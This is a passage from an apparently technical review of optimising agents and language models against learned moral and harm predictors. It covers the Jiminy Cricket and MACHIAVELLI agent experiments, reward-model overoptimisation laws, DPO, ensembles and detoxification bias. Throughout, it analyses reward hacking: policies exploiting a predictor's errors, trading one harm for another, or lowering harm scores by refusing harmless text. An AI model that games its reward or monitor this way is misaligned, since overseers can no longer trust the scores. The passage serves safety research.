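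Training for consistency does not necessarily solve this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a language model with rewards based on its own assessment of its moral arguments. After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of pairs on highly ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But the model accepted the user's framing of the situation in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. Adding worked examples to the original model's prompt instead reduced order-dependent verdicts to 2.1%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0% of posts. Both changes would have looked like improvements on a test that only reordered the options.

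The most important of these weaknesses depends on what the policy controls. A policy that writes the description the predictor reads can choose the point of view and the framing, but usually not the order of the answer options or the evaluation procedure. Framing is therefore the weakness it could most easily learn to exploit.

### Steering agents in Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested a moral-judgment model as a conscience for agents playing 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every point where a player could do something morally significant. They graded harmful acts from 1 (such as trespassing) to 3 (such as killing a person). The games often reward bad behaviour. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that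 earned reward were immoral.

The researchers used an existing agent called CALM. At each step, the language model GPT-2 proposes commands, such as "open door", and a second network estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each command $a$ in situation $s$, meaning the reward the agent can expect if it chooses that command. Commands with higher values are more likely to be chosen. The conscience changes the values to

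$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

where $f(a)$ is a score for how immoral the command is and $\tau$ is a threshold. The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The score comes from RoBERTa-large, trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS, which reads the command as a short sentence ("I open door."). The researchers set $\gamma$ to 10. With CALM's rule for turning values into probabilities, this makes a flagged command about 22,000 times less likely than an unflagged one of equal value, so the conscience works almost like a veto.

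For comparison, they replaced the classifier with the true annotations. They also tested both kinds of conscience as a penalty, subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward after each immoral action. The table shows each agent's average immorality per episode (the sum of the grades of all its harmful acts towards others) and the share of the available score it earned.

| Agent | Immorality | Score earned |
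|---|---|---|
| Random choice among proposed commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM with no conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty from the classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Lowered values from the classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty from the true annotations | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Lowered values from the true annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Lowering the values of commands flagged by the classifier cut immorality by 39%, with almost no loss of score. (The paper's text gives a reduction of 64%, but its tables support 39%.) Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for just over half the total reduction. In *Starcross*, the agent scored slightly below zero with or without the conscience, so its bad behaviour there was not earning it points.

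As in the Atari experiments, a penalty was less effective than blocking. Even with the true annotations, the penalty left almost ten times as much immorality as lowering the values did.

The researchers also tried a classifier trained on the utilitarian part of ETHICS. It was worse than the commonsense classifier at recognising immoral commands, and agents using it had a higher overall immorality score, 2.44. But their score for the gravest acts, such as killing a person, was lower, at 0.040 compared with 0.054 for agents using the commonsense classifier. A predictor that makes more errors overall can therefore still be better at preventing the worst outcomes.

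### What the gap between the learned and the true conscience measures

Replacing the classifier with the true annotations lowered immorality from 1.90 to 0.13, so the learned conscience achieved only about 41% of the possible reduction. The shortfall has several causes besides the agent exploiting the classifier's mistakes, so it does not measure that exploitation alone.

The classifier makes errors partly because it reads only the command, so it cannot tell whether a lamp is being taken from an empty house or from its owner. The annotations depend on what happens in the game, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that judging an action sometimes requires knowing its consequences. Errors also arise because the text is unfamiliar. The classifier learned from full sentences about everyday life and then had to judge terse commands in fantasy and detective games.

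The classifier was also weak before any agent trained against it. The researchers used GPT-2 to generate 100 commands at each step of the expert walkthroughs and tested how well the classifier identified the immoral ones. Given one immoral command and one other, it scored the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time. They then set the threshold so that the classifier would flag 10% of the acceptable commands.

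If the classifier's scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, these two figures imply that it flagged only about a third of the immoral commands. A classifier that misses the other two-thirds could easily leave as much immorality as the experiment found, even if the agent never learned to exploit its errors. The estimate of a third is crude, because the trained agent visits different situations and the immorality measure weights acts by severity, but it means the gap is not good evidence that the agent exploited the classifier.

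A more direct test would compare the classifier's miss rate on commands the trained agent chooses with its miss rate on the other commands proposed in the same situations. If the agent had learned to exploit the classifier, the first rate would be higher, and it would rise during training. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the agent with a conscience behaved less immorally than the ordinary agent at every stage of training. This is mildly reassuring, because there was no late collapse like the one in Road Runner, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

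### MACHIAVELLI, where points and harm go together

Like the agents in Pong and Space Invaders, CALM seems to have had little reward to gain by evading its conscience, because training for reward made it only 14% more immoral than random choice. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) is a harder test in this respect. Its 134 text-based games contain more than 572,000 scenarios, each with a list of choices labelled for power-seeking and for harms such as deception and killing.

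Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran several agents on ten of the test games. One was an agent trained only for points. Another trained with the benchmark's own artificial conscience, which lowers the value of choices that a language model flags as immoral, harmful to others' well-being or power-seeking. Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the points-trained agent as it is and steers it during play. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation and mixed its preferences with the agent's:

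$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

The classifier has no influence on the agent's choices at $\alpha = 0$ and determines them entirely at $\alpha = 1$. The table gives violations relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100. The last three rows describe agents steered against one kind of violation at a time, so the "Killing" column, for example, comes from agents steered against killing. The totals in these rows are averages over the different targets.

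| Agent | Points earned | Killing | Deception | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| Trained with the artificial conscience | 27.7% | 102 | 98 | 106 |
| Steered during play, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6% | 101 | 79 | 100 |
| Steered during play, $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9% | 50 | 65 | 95 |
| True annotations | 13.1% | 30 | 34 | 82 |

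Training for points raised violations by 62%, a much stronger link between reward and harm than in Jiminy Cricket. With the artificial conscience, the agent avoided most of this increase and lost only about 7% of its points. Steering at $\alpha = 0.5$ reduced violations slightly more, but the agent lost almost half its points. This is probably because an agent that trains with a conscience can learn other ways to earn points, while an agent steered only during play cannot. The same learning would also let an agent discover harmful choices that the conscience fails to flag. Violations fell sharply here, so the agent must have found mostly less harmful routes.

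The agent with the artificial conscience still committed slightly more violations than random choice, and the reason is unclear. The conscience may have missed some harmful choices, or it may have discouraged the choices it flagged without effectively banning them, since its weights were only 1 or 2, compared with 10 in Jiminy Cricket. Results from the agent that used the true annotations do not show why, because that agent tried only to avoid violations and earned about as many points as random choice.

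The last two rows are a fairer comparison because only the conscience steers the agent in both. Across the ten kinds of violation, agents steered by a classifier committed on average 68% as many violations of the targeted kind as agents choosing at random, and agents steered by the true annotations committed 34% as many. In tests on new games, the classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy and caught 89.6% of violations on average, so steering by them left more harm than these figures might suggest. Their errors may not be the only reason, because the method makes flagged choices less likely, in proportion to the classifier's confidence, but still allows them.

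Steering against one kind of harm could also increase another. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from killing and physical harm, deception and spying tended to rise. They suggest this is because the games often offer a milder violation, such as a lie, as the alternative to violence. An agent can therefore score well on a predictor of one kind of harm by committing another, even if the predictor makes no mistakes.

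### How hard the agents searched

None of these agents searched very hard for weaknesses in its conscience. CALM trained for 15,000 steps in eight parallel copies of each game, while the Atari agent needed 16 million frames to get past the Road Runner Blocker. CALM also earned less than 4% of the available score. The expert walkthroughs, which complete the games, had an average immorality of 14.12 per episode, so later progress may require harmful acts that CALM never got far enough to encounter. The finding that a conscience barely lowers the score therefore applies only to agents that made little progress.

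The MACHIAVELLI agents explored their games more thoroughly. Each trained for 50,000 steps on a game with at most 2,000 scenarios, enough to visit every scenario 25 times on average. If a harmful choice earned points and the conscience failed to flag it, the agent had a reasonable chance of finding it. But the agent could only pick from choices the games' writers had provided, so it could not invent a harmful action or reword one to look innocent. CALM had more freedom because GPT-2 wrote its commands. If the classifier flagged one command but passed another with the same effect, CALM could learn to prefer the second.

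Both sets of experiments relied on simple agents. In 2025, Mujtaba and colleagues still trained a small network whose basic design dates from 2016. They also used a language model, LLaMA 2 7B, as a player, and it earned 12.8% of the points, barely more than random choice did. These results are weak evidence about current language models, which can plan many steps ahead and write their own descriptions of their actions.

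Jiang and colleagues cite work by Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), who used Delphi as a source of human values for agents learning to play interactive stories. Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi as a filter on writing. A language model proposed several candidates for each sentence of a short story, and Delphi chose the one it rated most morally positive. Human readers judged how caring and fair the stories were and how well their characters fared. The journal version reports that the stories filtered by Delphi scored 12.1% to 30.5% higher than the best alternatives, with no loss in writing quality.

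People rather than Delphi judged the result, so it is useful evidence that choosing outputs by a moral-judgment model's score can improve what people care about, despite the model's errors. But choosing among a few candidate sentences is very mild optimisation. A stronger test would keep increasing the number of candidates until the human ratings stopped improving.

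## Measuring overoptimisation with a stand-in for human judgment

Finding the point at which extra candidates stop helping takes many human ratings, because the differences in quality are small and the experimenter has to measure them again at every level of optimisation. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these ratings by replacing the human raters with a large reward model, called the gold reward model, which stays fixed and defines which answers are good. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on a limited set of its labels, as an ordinary reward model is trained on labels from people. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check how good the outputs really were.

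The labels in these experiments record which of two answers is better overall, not which is harmful. The experiments are still relevant to a predictor of disapproval, because it also learns from a limited set of labels, and a developer who optimises against it needs to know how soon its errors start to outweigh the benefit.

### The gold model and its proxies

The gold model has 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained language models to follow written instructions. Gao and colleagues had a policy write 100,000 pairs of answers to such instructions, and marked the answer in each pair that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

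The researchers then optimised against the proxy in one of two ways, usually with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters. Best-of-n samples $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy itself in small steps towards answers that the proxy scores highly. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold score of 1 therefore means an answer is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

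One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table gives some of the answers that best-of-n selected using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| Answers drawn ($n$) | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
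| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten draws are enough to find the right answer, and further draws replace it with wrong answers that have higher proxy scores. The gold score varies erratically on a single question like this, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions. The last row also shows a fault in the gold model, which scores the pothole above the sponge. The gold model is a convenient definition of quality for an experiment, but people would disagree with some of its scores.

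### Two laws for the rise and fall

Averaged over questions, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score $R$ with two formulas, in which $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

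They use the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so doubling the change to a policy roughly quadruples the divergence. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement, and $\beta$ describes the counteracting effect that grows with distance. Both coefficients differ between methods and can vary with the proxy.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ and its height is $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the formulas give these values:

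| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 2 | 20.1 |
| KL divergence at the peak (nats) | 4 | 403 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1 | 5.0 |
| KL divergence where the gold score returns to zero (nats) | 16 | 2,981 |

The example uses the same coefficients in both columns only to show the shapes of the curves. Real coefficients differ between the methods, so the heights in the table aren't evidence that reinforcement learning does five times better.

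In best-of-n, where $\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - (n-1)/n$, 1,000 draws give a KL of about 6 nats and 60,000 draws give about 10. In the example, the gold score peaks at about 147 draws and then declines slowly as n grows. It is the same at 22,000 draws as at six, and the whole gain is lost only at about 24 million.

The reinforcement-learning peak is far more sensitive to the coefficients than the best-of-n peak, because $\alpha/\beta$ is in an exponent. If $\beta$ falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the best-of-n peak moves from 4 nats to 6.25, but the reinforcement-learning peak moves from 403 nats to 2,981. A slightly better proxy could therefore allow much more training before the peak, though a developer who slightly misjudges $\beta$ could also be badly wrong about when to stop.

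Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes, without deriving them from a theory. The evidence for the best-of-n law is stronger because they chose it using data up to 1,000 draws and then tested it at up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning law probably fails near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, the only score that a developer without a gold model can see.

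KL divergence also grows at very different rates in the two methods. In best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of $n$, whereas in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With reinforcement learning, the gold score both rises and falls more slowly as KL divergence increases. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be far too loose or too strict for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although the gold score peaked higher with reinforcement learning.

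### Proxy size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In the best-of-n fits, both coefficients change smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ is about the same for every proxy, while $\beta$ shrinks as the proxy grows. Policies therefore improve at a similar rate at first, but with a larger proxy they can train for longer before they get worse.

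More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while a single pass over 8,000 different ones did substantially better, because the proxies had lacked varied examples.

The researchers compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy wrote better answers from the start and so gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, although the researchers had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They caution that two sizes are too few to rule out a trend.

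Developers often add a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward in proportion to how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had no more effect on it than stopping training early would have had. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

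### Why random error alone cannot produce the fall

Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores is the regressional effect of random error. This effect cannot make the expected gold score fall if the gold score $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed. With both centred on zero, an output with proxy score $c$ has an expected gold score of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

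The fraction shrinks as the error's variance grows, but it always stays above zero. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for small errors with other distributions, as long as the gold score is normally distributed.

The gold score falls only if the proxy's error depends on the kind of output. Gao et al. give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and optimisation then lengthens answers past the point where length helps. They had seen policies do this in other experiments with the same kind of data. They therefore expect such extremal effects to account for most of the fall and most of the $\beta$ term. They attribute the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores to regressional effects. This division is an interpretation of the curves, since they did not sort individual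 errors by cause.

The distinction affects what fresh labels can achieve. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, collecting new labels and retraining the proxy before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement-learning law implies an extra gold score of $\beta d \log k$. In the worked example, four stages would raise the gold score at $d = 20.1$ from 5.0 to 12.0. All of this gain comes from the $\beta$ term, so relabelling does not reduce random error here. Under the formula, the gain also grows without limit as $k$ increases, which cannot be right. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down once the stages became too short, but they did not test it.

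### How far more comparisons can help

Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, based on a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant, so $p$ measures how much different prompts overlap. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the expected gain in gold reward over the starting policy is at most

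$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound has two parts, one set by how far the policy moves and the other by the amount of data. The starting policy chooses without any information about rewards, and moving $K$ nats away from it can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which at most $2pM$ on average are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has no information to distinguish between responses outside the comparisons, so it can do no better than pick the best response in them. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws grows only about as fast as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, which is why extra data helps so slowly.

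At $p = 1$, the limit on the gain is $4.45\sigma$ with 10,000 comparisons and $6.18\sigma$ with 100 million, so ten thousand times as much data multiplies the limit by only about 1.4. At $p = 0.01$, the limit is lower, but the same increase in data multiplies it by about 1.65.

The bound also suggests how far to optimise. At $p = 1$, 10,000 comparisons support about 9.9 nats of optimisation, which best-of-n reaches at roughly 54,000 draws. Optimising further cannot raise the ceiling, and Aouad and colleagues warn that it risks overoptimisation.

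Their theory doesn't predict a fall, however, because the proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of each reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy never lowers the expected gold reward. The fall must come from the ways in which a real proxy, a neural network, departs from this ideal. The model is also pessimistic in assuming that comparisons give no information about responses that weren't compared. Real reward models generalise to similar responses, which is why developers train them. The formula is therefore more useful for its shape than as a literal limit on a particular system.

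To test the shape, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$. They fitted straight lines to these peaks against different functions of $M$. The table gives the results for the smallest proxy, where an $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect fit.

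| Predicted growth with $M$ | $R^2$, exact labels | $R^2$, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The noisy labels differed from the exact ones in 33.6% of comparisons. In both columns, logarithmic growth clearly fits the data better than growth with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fit almost equally well. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ had a clearer advantage when the labels were exact. The choice between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ matters for extrapolation because, between 10,000 and 100 million comparisons, $\log M$ doubles while its square root grows by a factor of 1.4.

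The fit is surprisingly good given the theory's assumptions, since the gold scores on the four prompts the researchers examined were skewed towards low values rather than normally distributed. The fit is also close from 600 comparisons upwards, with little sign of the threshold that Gao and colleagues saw near 2,000, perhaps because newer pretrained models need fewer examples.

But the experiment varied the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts and not from more comparisons. The researchers also did not train a policy. They tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights the same 8,192 answers, so optimisation could not reach an answer that the starting policy had not written.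 They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, takes pairs of answers that people have compared and adjusts the policy to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy then has no separate proxy to exploit, but this does not necessarily prevent overoptimisation.

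Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimisation in policies trained with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to judge how often each policy's summary was better than the one in the dataset. As policies moved further from their starting point, this win rate rose and then fell. In runs that allowed large movements, most policies did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest policy got worse almost at once, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

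The reinforcement-learning law fits these win rates well, but a curve with the same shape as the best-of-n law fits them about equally well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate, but we can't tell from them which formula is better.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, which very different policies can minimise. Suppose a policy can give answer A, B or C, and the dataset contains one comparison preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. This is true of a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B, but also of one that nearly always gives C and is equally unlikely to give A or B, even though the data contain no information about C's quality. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible answers, so training can move probability onto many answers that nobody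 has compared.

DPO implicitly assigns each answer a reward, based on how much more likely the trained policy is to give it than the starting policy was. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of this implicit reward on preference pairs had little or no relation to how good the policy's summaries were. The relation was weak for IPO, and existed only because larger models did better on both measures.

Separate judges can also be accurate on a test set but work poorly as rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes about short stories, then used its verdicts to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories. But when the judges were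 used as rewards to train a writing policy, the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a better peak in seven of eight matched settings.

Training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. A policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at 803 on an Elo scale, which rates players by their wins against each other. It then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy that had learned from the untrained judge for the same amount of training. The more accurate judge was therefore better if the developer stopped at the right moment, but slightly worse if training continued too long. A policy that learned from an answer-only judge of the same size peaked at 961.

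Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimisation. The later results count against relying on this, at least across different kinds of judge. Raychev and colleagues note that their two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning may not explain the difference in results. Their results also depend on a learned gold judge, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

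### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

One remedy is to train several proxies and mark down any output on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with groups of five proxies, and either took the lowest of the five scores or reduced the average score according to the variance. Even with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, the gold score did not fall under either rule in best-of-n up to 12,500 draws. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the fall. With a single proxy, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and it substantially reduced the gold score. But ensembles help only when their members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that proxies built on the same pretrained model tend to overrate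 the same outputs. Separate pretraining for each proxy helped, yet policies still learned to write summaries that were too long or too short, because all the proxies shared the error. Pessimism is also possible with one proxy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n gets worse once $n$ is large enough, and give a sampling rule that avoids this by limiting how strongly it favours outputs that are rare under the starting policy. The proxy's error still limits how good the chosen output can be. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tests a related method on grid worlds and simulated robots, and states that scoring by disagreement assumes errors are larger where models or annotators disagree more. A harm that no annotator thought of could easily violate this assumption, because every model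 may confidently score the output as harmless.

### From average quality to false acceptances

When a developer uses predicted disapproval as a penalty, the policy optimises against a learned score much as it does in these experiments. The developer can reasonably expect outputs to become more acceptable on average at first and less acceptable later, and can expect larger predictors and more varied labels to delay the decline. The fitted coefficients will not apply, because they already differ between proxies and methods. A veto or filter resembles the experiments less closely, because a policy gains nothing by lowering the predicted disapproval of an output that already passes. The pressure to find the predictor's errors then comes from the task reward.

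The larger difference is that both laws describe an average. Suppose optimisation makes ordinary replies one standard deviation better, but also raises the share of dangerous replies from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Even if the gold model scores a dangerous reply five standard deviations below an ordinary one, the extra dangerous replies lower the average by only about 0.005 standard deviations. Wrongly accepting one dangerous reply can do more damage than many slightly better replies can offset, so the developer should stop while the curve is still rising.

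KL divergence is just as insensitive to rare events. Raising the probability of an output from $q$ to $s$, and changing nothing else except to scale the other outputs down, costs

$$s\log\frac{s}{q} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-q}$$

nats. An increase from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 costs about 0.006 nats, much less than the 0.19 nats that best-of-n uses in going from one draw to two. A KL limit tight enough to prevent this increase would prevent almost all useful training as well. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

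A low average error gives little protection either. If a predictor scores outputs from 0 to 1 and is perfect except on one output in 10,000, where it is completely wrong, its root-mean-square error is 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound that captures this problem. However a method selects outputs, there are cases where it falls short of a better policy by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2},$$

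where $\varepsilon^2$ is the proxy's mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs. $C$ measures how heavily the better policy relies on outputs that are rare under the starting policy. If it chooses only from a particular 1 in 10,000 of them, $C$ is 10,000, and an error of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 0.25.

A gold-model experiment could measure false acceptances by counting the harmful outputs that the proxy passes at each distance, instead of averaging scores. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 outputs, none of them harmful. A gold model can easily label that many. The experiment would still miss any harm that both models fail to detect, and Gao and colleagues list correlated reward models among the reasons their results might not transfer to human judgment.

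## Language models trained to lower a harm score

The gold-model experiments used labels for overall quality, so a policy could raise its score only by writing something that looked better. A score for harm alone is easier to improve, because a language model can lower it by saying less. A refusal usually scores as harmless, and so does a bland reply that avoids the subject. Since 2021, researchers have seen versions of this with toxicity classifiers, preference models and guard models. Most of these policies could lower their scores enough by giving up harmless text that the predictor flagged, without having to find harmful text that it passed. This mainly disadvantaged people whose dialect, identity or questions resembled the harmful examples in the training data.

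### Toxicity scores after strong detoxification

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on annotated online comments. Under its definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

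The researchers used three methods, alone and together. The first removed documents with high toxicity scores from the training data, and the strictest threshold kept only 22% of the documents. The second filtered outputs by generating up to four continuations of a prompt and stopping at the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or keeping the lowest-scoring one if none scored that low. The third, PPLM, steered the model's internal representations during generation towards text that a small classifier rated as non-toxic. None of these is reinforcement learning, so the optimisation was fairly mild.

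For each prompt, the researchers drew 25 short continuations and checked whether Perspective API scored any above 0.5. Using all three methods together cut the share of prompts with at least one such continuation from 87% to 8% for toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% for non-toxic ones.

At least three annotators then rated each of 300 continuations per version of the model. Their average ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so detoxification did reduce toxicity. But among the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75, annotators found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as detoxification got stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these high-scoring continuations were false positives.

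Detoxifying a language model can lower the share of a classifier's flags that are correct, even if the classifier's error rates never change. Suppose 400 of 10,000 continuations are toxic, and a classifier flags 90% of the toxic ones and 1% of the rest. It flags 360 toxic continuations and 96 harmless ones, so 79% of its flags are correct. If detoxification reduces the toxic continuations to 20, the same classifier flags 18 toxic ones and about 100 harmless ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct.

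The result therefore means that a developer who keeps lowering the score will mostly be removing harmless text. It is not evidence that the model learned to fool the classifier, as the Road Runner agent did. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether further reductions in the score would lower toxicity as people judge it or only add to the side effects. When they trained a model on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of its outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

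Annotators found the outputs about as grammatical and comprehensible as before, but the side effects showed up in the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts real text. The most strictly filtered model predicted web text about as poorly as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, as intended, but also by 7% on the least toxic ones.

### Text by and about minority groups

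Loss increased more for text about some groups than others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, its loss rose more for the sentences about women than for those about men, and more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. The largest increase was for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The filter therefore created new differences between groups and enlarged existing ones.

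Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 with four detoxification methods. They measured perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts text. One of the methods, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "Muslim".

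They also compared the White-Aligned tweets with equivalents in African-American English, so that the tweets differed in dialect but not in subject. Without detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on the African-American English tweets. With GeDi, a method that steers the model using a second, smaller language model, it was almost 400 times higher when the steering was strong. Crowdworkers also compared how the detoxified and original models continued half-finished tweets. They preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often when the tweet was in African-American English as when it was White-Aligned.

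Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the words for those groups appear disproportionately in toxic examples. A classifier can learn both patterns, and more data with the same biases would not prevent this. A language model trained or guided by the classifier then avoids the dialect and the words.

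A developer who trusted the automatic score could easily make this worse. Welbl and colleagues prompted their strictly filtered model with the beginnings of tweets in both dialects. By the same 25-continuation measure, it produced toxic text for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the White-Aligned English ones, which suggests that it needed more detoxification on African-American English. Human raters, however, found average toxicity of 0.02 for African-American English and 0.04 for White-Aligned English, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each.

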